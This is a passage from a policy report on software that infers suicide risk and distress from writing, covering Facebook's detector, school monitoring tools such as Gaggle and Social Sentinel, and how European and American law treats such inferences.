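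The World Economic Forum's *Facebook is using machine learning to prevent suicide* (2017) quotes Facebook's one claim about accuracy, that its AI is "more accurate" than users' reports. That is an undemanding comparison, since users also report jokes. The company's regular statistics, in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, measure how much suicide and self-injury content the platforms acted on, how much of it they found before anyone complained, and how much they later restored. They don't measure whether the people who wrote the posts got help.

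In February 2019 the biostatistician Barnett and the psychiatrist Torous criticised Facebook in *Ethics, transparency, and public health* for running a health intervention without the safeguards of health research. CBS News reported that they wanted Facebook to meet the standards of clinical research, including review by outside experts and informed consent. According to The London Economic, they also pointed out that little was known about the reviewers' credentials or the outcomes of the roughly 3,500 emergency calls. Torous had already called the programme "black box medicine" in a New York Times investigation, according to Advisory Board (2019).

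Facebook maintained that it was not practising medicine. "We're not doctors, and we're not trying to make a mental health diagnosis," Dan Muriello, one of the engineers, had told Card the previous September. In 2021 the company added a notice to its articles about the tool, stating that the algorithms "are not intended to diagnose or treat any mental health or other condition". Barnett and Torous's complaint holds even if Facebook was not diagnosing its users, because a call that brings police to a person's door is an intervention with or without a diagnosis, and researchers can study its effects.

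In *On Social Suicide Prevention*, Toomey calls it "misguided and alarmist" to regulate the detector like medicine, and warns against rejecting a good tool because it is imperfect. A randomised trial would be awkward, since it would mean ignoring flags for half of the people in danger. Facebook could still learn a lot without one. It could publish the share of flags that reviewers dismiss, and ask emergency services what they found when they arrived.

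In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019), the legal scholar Mason Marks lists unnecessary confinement, violent confrontations with police and an increased risk of suicide as possible harms. In *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (2019), published in The Regulatory Review, Marks later concluded that the risks were high and the benefits unclear, and that Facebook should do less of this monitoring.

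At least one of these fears has some basis in a reported case. Facebook flagged a woman's post and called the police, who found her and made her go to hospital for an assessment, although she told them that she wasn't suicidal. The case shows that a flagged post can lead to someone losing their liberty for a few hours. It can't show how often such visits go badly, and the flag may still have been right, because people in danger sometimes deny that they're suicidal.

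Halsband and Heinrichs approach the same problem through the ethics of rescue. A passer-by who sees a man about to jump from a bridge ought to try to stop him. A maintenance firm whose cameras happen to show people climbing the railings is in a different position because it would have to pay for staff and a rescue system before it could help anybody. They conclude that Facebook has no duty to run its detector and earns no moral merit by doing so, though they think private companies can play an important part if they follow rules that respect users' autonomy. Their test for a duty of rescue, taken from a standard work on medical ethics, requires, among other things, that the help will probably prevent the harm. Without data on outcomes, it is hard to judge whether Facebook's calls meet that condition.

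### The European Union's version

When Facebook began using the detector abroad in 2017, it left out the European Union. A spokesperson told VICE News that this was "a sensitive issue" and would not confirm the reason. Reporters pointed to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Becker's Hospital Review's *Here’s why Facebook’s suicide-screening tool is used in the US* explained that American medical privacy law covers hospitals and insurers but not the data that Facebook's algorithm creates.

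Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Facebook for the whole EU, later gave a fuller account in its *Annual Report 2020* (2021). Facebook approached the regulator in early 2019 with a plan to scan posts and pass the details of users at risk to police and voluntary organisations. The regulator questioned the legal basis for this and the safeguards for health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most other data. Facebook relied on an exemption for processing in the public interest. The regulator suggested that Facebook first consult public health authorities across Europe, a process the pandemic then slowed. Helen Dixon, the commissioner, told The Journal's *'Needed further thinking'* (2021) that Facebook seemed satisfied to accept the regulator's view.

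In late 2020 Facebook proposed using the detector in the EU only to enforce its content rules, and the regulator had no significant concerns. From November 2020, Facebook and Instagram could automatically make a suspect post harder to find, or delete it if the software rated it very likely to break the rules. The software could not send the post to a reviewer who might have helped its author.

This arrangement protects other users from distressing material and keeps the poster's name from the police. But it may be worse for the poster than having no detector, because a deleted post can no longer alert a friend, and a post that the platform stops recommending reaches fewer people. In a testimonial on Meta's *Suicide prevention* page, the head of an American suicide-prevention charity similarly warns that when someone's pain is "shared and then removed", others have missed a chance to save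 a life.

But in Britain, which had left the EU, Meta began sending posts to its reviewers in April 2022, after talks with the health department and the data-protection regulator. The reviewers could refer authors to organisations such as Samaritans.

The EU seems to remain an exception. *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* (Bernard, 2024) reviews the risk reports that large platforms must file there. According to the review, Meta said that legal restrictions prevented it from using its detectors to look for suicide and self-injury content in Facebook groups. Meta's current page still describes the technology as a way to get people help "in many countries", rather than everywhere.

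Outside the EU, Meta is extending the idea to conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. In July 2026 it began alerting parents who use Instagram's supervision tools in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada if a teenager's chat suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. A person reviews every flagged chat before an alert is sent, and Meta alerts the parent if the case is ambiguous. It is also building a way to contact emergency services about chats by both adults and teenagers. Shauna Pomerantz, who studies childhood and youth at Brock University, told CTV News that young people are good at finding words that "don't trip the wires". If teenagers use such words, the detector will miss their chats, and the chatbot may also fail to direct them to a helpline.

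### The document leaked in Australia

On 1 May 2017, about two months after the American tests began, The Australian reported that it had obtained an internal document from Facebook's Australian office. According to the newspaper, the document explained that Facebook could monitor posts, photos and interactions to work out when users as young as 14 felt "stressed", "defeated", "anxious" or "useless". It offered advertisers insight into the "moments when young people need a confidence boost".

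Facebook acknowledged that one of its researchers in Australia had done the analysis, that staff had shared it with an advertiser, and that the work had bypassed the company's review process. It called the article misleading and said, "Facebook does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state." It also said the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used the analysis to target advertisements.

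The two sides therefore agreed that Facebook had studied the emotions of young users and shown the results to an advertiser. They disagreed about what the advertiser could do with those results. Targeting a particular 15-year-old within minutes of a miserable post is different from charting how teenagers' moods change over the week, but the chart still has commercial uses. If it shows that confidence is lowest on Mondays, a cosmetics company can advertise to every 15-year-old girl on Mondays without knowing how any one of them feels. Facebook's denial could be entirely accurate without ruling out this kind of advertising.

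Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, made the more serious allegation under oath in April 2025. She told a US Senate subcommittee that the company could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds were feeling worthless or helpless, and shared this information with advertisers. For example, if a girl deleted a selfie, an advertiser might see a good moment to sell her a beauty product. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims", and its 2017 statement contradicts her on the targeting of teenagers.

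Wynn-Williams worked at Facebook when the document leaked, so her account carries more weight than an outsider's suspicion. But she was in a bitter dispute with the company, which had dismissed her and gone to arbitration to stop her promoting a memoir about her time there. Her testimony is a strong reason to look for records of an advertiser choosing or buying such a category, but it can't replace them. Such records would go a long way towards settling the matter.

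No public evidence suggests that Facebook gave advertisers the scores from its suicide detector. But Marks lists the transfer of such data to advertisers and data brokers as one of the risks of suicide prediction, and nothing in the technique prevents it. If a system infers that a student is sleepless, lonely and losing interest in old pleasures, a reviewer could use that inference to send a helpline number, but a shop could also use it to offer sleeping tablets, or a casino to offer a free bet.

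Explaining the score better would not prevent this, just as it would not have kept Radar's alerts from bullies. An advertiser could use the line about being awake till four to decide what to sell and at what hour.

Limits on how data is used have to come from rules about purpose. The Irish regulator obtained one such limit before Facebook launched its dating service in the EU in October 2020. Facebook agreed not to use sensitive data from the service, such as users' sexual preferences and religious beliefs, for advertising.

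## Monitoring of students' writing in American schools

Many American schools pay for software that scans what students write for signs that they might harm themselves or others. O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, cite a survey in which nine in ten secondary-school teachers reported that their schools used such technology. Unlike Facebook's reviewers, school staff know the student whose writing is flagged, which should help them judge the flag. But they can also suspend the student or call the police. A child who needs a school laptop for homework can't easily refuse the monitoring.

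### Public posts and school accounts

Two former university police chiefs launched Social Sentinel in the mid-2010s to scan public social-media posts for threats and signs of suicide. One of them, Gary Margolis, wrote that colleges needed a "digital beat cop". The Dallas Morning News and a reporting programme at the University of California, Berkeley, found that at least 37 colleges and 52 Texas school districts had used the service since 2015. The Pulitzer Center's *Tracked* (2022), which contains the full story, lists annual prices of $12,750 to $24,500 for three of the colleges. Navigate360 bought the company in 2020 and later renamed the service Navigate360 Detect.

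A program that scans public posts can only estimate who is connected with the school. *Schools Are Deploying Massive Digital Surveillance Systems. The Results Are Alarming* (Herold, 2019) describes a 31-year-old comic-book artist in Texas who tweeted that she would die for her cats. Social Sentinel flagged the tweet as a possible threat and alerted the local school district's superintendent and police chief, among others.

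Such a program also can't access private messages. The school district in Uvalde, Texas, had bought Social Sentinel before a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers there in May 2022. The gunman had been writing in private chats, according to The Texas Tribune's *More Texas schools are investing in online student surveillance* (2022).

Gaggle monitors school-provided accounts, so the text it scans can be traced to a particular student's account. It scans emails, documents, chats and web searches on school laptops at any hour, and on a student's own device whenever the student is logged in to a school account. About 1,500 districts use it to monitor some 6 million students, according to *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press.

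*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* identified 14 companies that monitor students online, 12 of which advertised doing so around the clock, wherever the student was. One of them, Bark, offers free tools that check images and video as well as text. More than 2,600 districts were using these tools at the time of *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*. Students whose only computer belongs to the school expose more of their lives to this software than classmates who own a laptop.

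### From a match to a phone call

Suppose a student keeps a diary in a school Google Doc and writes one night that it would be easier not to wake up. Gaggle's model flags the passage and sends a screenshot to a company employee. If the employee thinks it could be serious, Gaggle alerts the school, by phone if the danger seems imminent. In the rare cases when nobody answers, Gaggle may ask the police for a welfare check, as Facebook does. Otherwise the school decides whether to send the student to a counsellor, call the parents or involve the police. A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, told Bryan and Lurye about getting three or four alerts a month. In about half of these cases, the district contacts parents immediately.

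The employee can discard obvious mistakes, but sees only a screenshot. Many companies seem to skip human review, since only six of the 14 that O'Daffer and colleagues studied advertised a team of reviewers. They counted Gaggle among the other eight, although both Bryan and Lurye and Education Week (2021) describe its reviewers. The discrepancy is probably because the researchers used only company websites.

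Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, interviewed dozens of school staff, parents and others for *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024). They reported in Time that many schools send suicide alerts straight to the police at weekends and in holidays, because no staff are there to read them. If the student wrote the diary entry on a Saturday, a police officer might read it before anyone from the school did.

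### How schools judged the alerts

Companies rarely disclose how many of their alerts are false, so most figures come from public records. In *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Lurye (2025) analysed alerts from Lawrence, Kansas, and reported totals that officers gave at school-board meetings in Polk County, Florida. A second Dallas Morning News story, which the Rainforest Journalism Fund carries, examined posts that Social Sentinel had flagged to four colleges.

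| Place and product | What the product flagged | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas (Gaggle) | More than 1,200 incidents in ten months | School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues |
| Polk County, Florida (Gaggle) | Nearly 500 alerts in four years | 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation |
| Vancouver, Washington (Gaggle) | Writing by nearly 2,200 students in a year, about 10 per cent of enrolment | Many serious alerts and many false ones, with no overall share |
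| Four colleges (Social Sentinel) | About 4,200 posts, November 2015 to March 2019 | Reporters found no imminent, serious threat |

Officials in Lawrence thought just over a third of the alerts deserved attention, and more than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. That share is close to the 30 per cent positive predictive value in the earlier worked example, but it covers alerts about violence and nudity as well as suicide, and it is based on school officials' opinions rather than clinical assessments. If Gaggle's employees had already discarded the obvious mistakes, the model's own output was even less accurate.

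About one in seven Polk County alerts led to a case under the Baker Act, a Florida law that lets authorities require a mental-health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others. That could mean either that the alerts found children in serious danger or that officers were quick to use the Act.

Social Sentinel's record looks much worse. Some school officials estimated that close to 99 per cent of its alerts were false, according to Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023). But the reporters who read the 4,200 posts applied a stricter test than Lawrence did. A depressed student's tweet may contain no imminent threat and still be a good reason for a counsellor to get in touch. Some colleges said the service had alerted them to struggling students.

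The Dallas Express reports that one Texas school district dropped Social Sentinel within a year because an anonymous tip line gave it better information, while another said the service had helped it intervene in time.

At Vancouver's School of Arts and Academics, about one student in four triggered a Gaggle alert, compared with one in ten across the district. Perhaps students at an arts school write more fiction. Staff called one student there to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene.

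These figures all concern alerts that somebody received. They give no idea of how many suicidal students the software missed.

### Students reached in time

Counsellors who support monitoring argue that children type things into a search engine or diary that they would not tell an adult. The Vancouver counsellor said that families often don't know their child is in trouble, and that the alerts create an opportunity to help. A colleague at one of the district's high schools said that an alert was a chance to get to know a student she hadn't met. KERA News (2022) reported that Gaggle's employees contacted a Texas school after seeing that a student was writing about suicide in a Google Doc.

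RAND's interviewees also described students at imminent risk whom the school's other programmes would not have found. K-12 Dive quotes RAND's conclusion that the alerts might allow a "proactive response and save lives". Officials in Lawrence credit the technology with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. In a district near Seattle, a middle-school pupil who may have been a trafficking victim used Gaggle to ask for help by writing messages that they knew staff would read.

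Research that O'Daffer and colleagues cite suggests that most parents and teachers support monitoring for such risks, while students' views are mixed. The mother of the girl who wrote the violent story worries about privacy, but told reporters she would also like to avoid a school shooting or a suicide.

Some students have suffered much worse consequences from a false alarm than an awkward conversation. If one such conversation were the only harm, a school could reasonably accept a great many false alarms to prevent a death.

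### What an alert can cost a student

In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made an offensive joke about killing people in an online chat, after friends had teased her about her tan. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers strip-searched her and did not let her parents speak to her until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had not used the product as intended and should have treated the joke as "a teachable moment". The school may have felt it had little choice, since a state law passed that year requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police.

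Alerts about distress can also lead to punishment. A teacher told RAND's researchers that the school had suspended a student with a mental-health problem instead of sending the student to a counsellor.

Even an accurate alert can do harm. Bryan and Lurye found at least six students in the Vancouver alerts whose writing may have revealed to school officials that they were gay or transgender, or were struggling with gender dysphoria. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an unsupportive family had learned of a student's identity because of an alert about self-harm. Another Durham student wrote something private for a mental health assignment after the teacher promised confidentiality. The teacher didn't know that the school was testing Gaggle, which passed the writing to officials. Most staff in Durham had found the software helpful, but in 2023 the board voted to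 stop using it.

The alerts create a store of sensitive material. Vancouver accidentally gave the reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, which anyone with the links could open without a password. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours. It leaves the links open until then so that staff who get an alert at night can read it quickly on their phones.

Some students respond by writing less. An Oklahoma teenager stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period, after she learned her district used Gaggle. The Vancouver counsellor said students find ways around the software once they know it is flagging them. Nobody seems to have counted how many do so. If the most distressed students are among them, schools will miss the students they bought the software to find.

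### Counting the lives saved

A Gaggle spokeswoman told Education Week that the company had saved 1,408 lives in a single year, a figure based on reports from school districts and on flagged writing that contained a "clear and definitive" suicide plan. That figure must include many students who would have survived without an alert. Even if 10 in every 100,000 students died by suicide each year, which is higher than the actual rate across all school ages, there would be about 600 deaths a year among the 6 million students Gaggle monitored in 2025.

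GoGuardian, another large supplier, says its work helped bring student suicides down to zero for four years, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. Suicides are so rare in any one district that this could be chance, particularly if the district bought the software after an unusually bad period.

RAND's researchers found no study that had followed flagged students to see whether they were really at risk, or counted the at-risk students the software missed. They also found no documentation of whether flagged students went on to get care. The California School Boards Association's *New research explores the use of AI tools* lists RAND's recommendations, which include tracking what happens to students after an alert. School officials told Bryan and Lurye that they don't measure how well the technology works.

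Researchers could compare districts that adopt the software with similar districts that haven't yet done so. Deaths would be too rare to compare, but hospital visits for self-harm might not be. Schools could also record whether staff already knew that a flagged student was in trouble. The police chief at North Central Texas College could remember only one potentially troubling alert from Social Sentinel. The department already knew about that student, who was in no imminent danger.

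Vancouver agreed to pay Gaggle $328,036 for three school years, roughly the cost of one more counsellor. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the RAND report, pointed out that more alerts won't prevent suicides if a school has too few counsellors to answer them. No study has examined whether the software helps more students than another counsellor would.

### Protests on the watch list

Social Sentinel said publicly that colleges could not use its service to monitor protests, but its representatives told several universities that the service could help with "mitigating" and "forestalling" them. The company also sent colleges a white paper on using social media to gather intelligence about demonstrations. The paper suggested that alerts could give insight into "leaders or agitators".

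Some colleges used the service in this way. In 2017 an analyst in Kennesaw State University's police department entered information about demonstrators and protest groups to find posts about a senator's town-hall meeting. Campus police at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill used it in 2018 to follow a protest against a Confederate statue. Records from North Carolina A&T show that a company employee suggested search terms about a cheerleader's complaint that the university had mishandled her rape report, and that the university's social-media manager asked the employee to add them. The university denies that it monitored the demonstrations and says the exchange was an attempt to sell it another product.

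The colleges could do this because Social Sentinel let customers add their own search terms through a feature called the Local+ List. The company also told one university police chief that he could upload a list of Twitter accounts to follow. A program that searches for "kill myself" can just as easily search for the name of a campaign group, and an alert that quotes a post about an upcoming march would be accurate.

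Navigate360 called the newspaper's findings inaccurate in many instances and "significantly outdated", and much of the evidence does date from before Navigate360 bought the company. Its chief executive said the service could not monitor protests and that the word "protest" was not in its engines. But the police chief at North Central Texas College, which was still a customer, told the newspaper that "protests" was one of the buzzwords it monitored.

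A written rule on how colleges could use the service might have helped. In 2015 Social Sentinel itself suggested that the University of North Texas forbid monitoring protests unless they threatened public safety, but it isn't clear whether the university did. None of the colleges that answered the newspaper's questions had a policy specifically for the service. After the first story appeared, a North Carolina legislator began an inquiry and UNC ended its contract, the Pulitzer Center later reported.

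### What counsellors and students learn

A Gaggle alert includes a screenshot of the writing that set it off, so school staff can check that the words are there, but they learn much less about why the model chose them. RAND's researchers complain that companies reveal little about how and when their software generates alerts, which makes it hard to test for bias against particular groups. Four of the companies that O'Daffer and colleagues studied also give each student a "wellness" or "risk" score. It is harder for a counsellor to start a useful conversation with a student about a score than about a sentence in a diary.

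Students often have less information about an alert than staff do. In Lawrence, Gaggle flagged pictures from a photography class as nudity, and they disappeared from the students' Google Drives. Students who had kept copies on their own devices could show that the alert was wrong, but anyone without a copy would have had to defend a picture they could no longer produce. Another Lawrence student said that Gaggle flagged her when she edited a friend's college essay, because the essay contained the words "mental health". Her explanation is plausible, but she can't confirm it without access to the model.

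A little more context should easily prevent some false alarms. If a student quotes Juliet's last words in an essay, a counsellor would learn more from the assignment's name and the surrounding paragraph than from a score. If the student saw the same screenshot as the counsellor, they could also explain it before the school called their parents.

### The lawsuit in Lawrence

The Lawrence school district signed a $162,000 contract with Gaggle in 2023, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*. Student journalists at Lawrence High School objected that the software could expose their confidential reporting material. Administrators agreed to exempt them, but the students allege that the district never honoured the exemption. In August 2025 nine current and former students sued the district, claiming that the monitoring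 violated their rights to free expression and freedom from unreasonable searches. The district denies violating their rights.

The district let its Gaggle contract end that summer and asked the judge to dismiss the lawsuit partly for that reason. Smith reported in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that the district didn't tell the court it had moved to ManagedMethods, which offers the same kind of monitoring. In spring 2026, Judge Kathryn Vratil ruled that changing suppliers did not end the case. She dismissed the claims of students who had already graduated and removed the school board and two administrators as defendants, but allowed the constitutional claims against the district to continue, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*.

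The students had also requested public records about the change of supplier, and the district had sought almost $13,000 to process their requests. In June, Vratil found that the district had not acted in good faith in delaying its response. In July, she ordered it to pay the students about $113,000 in legal fees and costs (Lawrence Journal-World, *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees*). Whether the monitoring itself is constitutional remains undecided. A jury trial is set for January 2027, according to *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026).

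## European and American law on inferring illness from posts

In the European Union, an employer, school or platform that wants to infer depression from someone's writing usually needs that person's explicit consent or a law that specifically allows it. If software alone then makes an important decision about the person, they can demand an explanation. The United States has no general rule of either kind, so the legal requirements there depend on who is reading the posts and why.

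### When a post becomes health data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits organisations from processing data "concerning health" unless an exception applies. The student's post about being awake till four mentions no diagnosis, so a company might argue that the post is ordinary personal data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union made that argument much harder to defend in 2022, in case C-184/20. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. Readers can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name, even though the name itself is not sensitive. The Court held that publishing data that allows such a deduction counts as processing sensitive data.

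Article 9 covers data "revealing" political opinions but data "concerning" health. The Court also held that this difference in wording does not mean health data need a more direct link to the person's condition, partly because the GDPR defines health data as data that "reveal" information about someone's physical or mental health.

The case was about sexual orientation, but its reasoning fits a depression detector well, since the detector is designed to make this kind of deduction. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. A company therefore can't avoid Article 9 by pointing out that its detector is often wrong, and the student with the sore wrist has the same protection as a student who is ill.

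Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* lists the exceptions, several of which are of limited use to employers and schools. European regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to something their employer wants, and pupils are in much the same position with their schools. The exception for employment law covers duties the law places on employers, and few employers could show that they have a duty to search their staff's posts for depression. The exception for vital interests applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. The exception for substantial public interest requires a basis in law, and doubts about Facebook's legal basis helped to keep its suicide alerts out of the EU.

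Platforms have a better argument when posts are public, because Article 9 exempts data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. The Court's broad reading may even help them. If the student's post is health data because a reader could infer depression from it, then the student published health data by posting it. But the student chose to publish a remark about sleep and a guitar, and may not know that software could treat it as evidence of an illness. In the Meta case, the Court looked for a clear choice to make the data public, which probably favours the student. Even if the exception applied, the platform would still need an ordinary legal basis for the processing and a purpose compatible with the one for which it collected the post.

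### Decisions made by software alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes on its own and that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. Its exceptions are narrower for decisions based on health data, which require explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

In 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, and the Court rejected the defence that a company supplying scores leaves the decision to its customer. By the same reasoning, if an employer rejects every applicant with a depression score above 0.60, the company that produced the score has made an automated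 decision about each of them.

Article 22 probably doesn't apply when a school counsellor reads the flagged passage, talks to the student and then decides whether to call home. It might apply if the counsellor approved every flag without reading the passages.

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that the customer must receive an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the requirement is to explain the procedure and principles, not to disclose the algorithm. If the company says the explanation would reveal trade secrets, an authority or court can examine the material in private and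 decide how much the customer may see.

The Court suggested that a company could tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. For a detector, this is close to the deletion test described earlier, and the student would learn that the sentence about the sister caused the flag. A fluent rationale about insomnia and abandoned hobbies would not meet the standard, because it would not explain how the software reached its result. In this report's terms, European law requires a faithful explanation, not just a plausible one.

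### Why the AI Act treats a diary differently from a face

Since February 2025, the EU's 2024 AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. At first sight, the ban seems to cover software that looks for despair in students' essays.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published that month, rule this out. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. The Commission applies the same limit to the ban, so the ban covers software that infers emotions from typing rhythm but not software that analyses written text. A school could therefore violate the ban by inferring emotions from how a student types a diary entry, but not by running a detector on the words.

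This reading is open to challenge because the article containing the ban does not use the defined term "emotion recognition system" or mention biometric data. It refers only to AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person". The European Commission defends the narrower reading as consistent with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. But it also explains the ban by the power that employers and schools have over people, and a school has the same power over students whether it reads their diaries or films their faces. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so the Court could still take the broader view.

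The guidelines are also unclear about depression. The Commission writes in one place that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition. But it writes elsewhere that a system for detecting burnout or depression at work or school "would remain prohibited", because the medical exception covers only therapeutic uses of approved medical devices. The second passage specifically mentions depression, so a company selling a detector that analyzes employees' voices should assume that the ban applies.

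The Act's separate ban on social scoring has no biometric condition, so it could still apply to a text-only detector. The ban covers systems that evaluate people over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, including inferred ones, if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context. One of the Commission's examples is a public agency that profiles families using parents' mental health and social behaviour, then removes children after minor lapses such as missed doctor's appointments. A landlord who rejected tenants because of a depression score based on years of forum posts might also break the ban.

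### Which detectors count as high-risk

Most other uses are legal under the AI Act, but those listed in Annex III count as high-risk. Companies that supply high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data and make human oversight possible. Organisations that use these systems have duties too. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) provide a basis for judging which text detectors would probably count as high-risk.

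| Use of a text-only detector | Probable status | Main duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Screening job applicants' posts | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Monitoring and evaluating employees' behaviour | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Assessing risk or setting prices for life or health insurance | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Diagnosing patients, if medical-device law requires an outside assessment | High-risk | 2 August 2028 |
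| Alerting school staff to a student's distress | Probably not high-risk | None |
| Finding suicidal posts on a platform | Probably not high-risk | None |

The entry for job applicants is the most certain. The European Commission describes a background check that analyses an applicant's social-network history and gives employers a risk score or an alert about "controversial online activity". It classes the system as high-risk and allows no exemption, because the system profiles people. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change that classification, though real human judgement can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

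Schools get more freedom. The high-risk entry for monitoring students covers only cheating and similar behaviour during tests. The Commission's draft expressly excludes a system that watches corridors and cafeterias and alerts staff to bullying. A system that scans documents for signs of self-harm seems to fall outside the entry too, but it could become high-risk if the school used its output to decide what level or type of education a student should get. The draft gives the example of software that uses psychological evaluations and medical histories to place students with special needs.

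The entry on emergency services does not appear to cover a platform's detector, even though the detector's flags can lead to a police visit. The entry concerns systems that classify emergency calls or dispatch responders, while a platform's reviewers only decide whether to contact emergency services. The draft can still change, so the classification of a text detector near the edge of a category remains uncertain.

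The dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A detector already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. But if the detector is intended for public authorities, its supplier and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design stays the same.

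### Article 86 and what a European can demand

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even if a human made the final decision. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A job applicant rejected by a manager who had seen their depression score could use this right, even though the manager's involvement might defeat a claim under Article 22 of the GDPR.

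The right's starting date is less clear. The Digital Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act, none of which contains Article 86. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended timetable, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. But the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. An applicant who invoked Article 86 today would have to argue that a system can be high-risk before the classification rules apply. A claim after 2 December 2027 would be safer, unless the detector was an older one covered by the concession.

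For now, a flagged person's main legal recourse is the GDPR. Suppose the student applies for a job in Lisbon and suspects that the employer ran a detector on the guitar post. The student can ask the employer for a copy of all the personal data it holds on them, including any score or label, and ask where the data came from and who received it. The employer normally has a month to reply. The student can then ask it to correct or delete the label, and can complain to the national data-protection authority for free. If the employer rejected the student and no human had a real say in the decision, the student can also demand an explanation, give their side and have a person reconsider.

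These rights are much less useful to people who don't know about the detector, such as the people whose tweets Samaritans Radar scanned. The GDPR generally requires organisations to tell people about such processing, but an organisation that ignores Article 9 may ignore this duty too.

### American rules for clinics, schools and employers

The privacy rules of HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, bind health insurers, most health-care providers, the clearing houses that process their claims, and companies that handle patient data for any of these. Many Americans assume that the law protects their health information everywhere. HIPAA protects the results if a clinic runs a detector on its patients' messages, but usually not if a social network runs the same detector on the same words. The rules also exclude most school records and the records that an employer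 holds as an employer.

Another federal law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, covers school records. Parents can inspect their child's education records and ask the school to correct them, and the school has 45 days to respond to a request for access. An alert that a school keeps on file may be such a record, though a counsellor's private notes and the records of a school's own police unit are not. These rights pass to the student at 18 or on entering college. Before then, a student who wants to see an alert about their sexuality may have to ask a parent, even if they don't want the parent to read it.

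Employers face stricter limits under the Americans with Disabilities Act. Before making a job offer, they can't ask applicants about disabilities or medically examine them, and they can examine existing employees only for reasons related to the job. A tool that an employer buys to detect depression looks a lot like a medical examination, but it is unsettled whether running one on public posts counts. The Act also protects people whom an employer wrongly believes to have an impairment. The student with the sore wrist could therefore have a claim if they could prove that they lost a job because of a false flag.

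That proof is easier to find if the employer bought the result from a background-check company. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the employer must get the applicant's written permission before obtaining such a report, and give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. The applicant can then dispute errors. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, treated a company that compiled reports on applicants' social media as subject to this law. These duties don't apply to an employer that runs a detector itself.

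### Broken promises and Washington's law

The FTC also acts against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. In 2023 it took action against BetterHelp, an online counselling service that had promised to keep its users' health data private. According to the FTC, the company had given users' email addresses, IP addresses and answers to a health questionnaire to Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising, without admitting wrongdoing. The following year the FTC brought a similar case against Cerebral, which offers mental-health treatment online.

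In the BetterHelp case, the FTC treated even an email address as sensitive, since being on BetterHelp's list showed that someone had sought therapy. The European Court reasoned similarly about partners' names. But both companies had broken their privacy promises. A platform that openly describes its detector in its terms of service would be harder to pursue, and the FTC would probably have to show that the detector treated users unfairly. Individuals can complain to the FTC but can't sue under the law it enforces.

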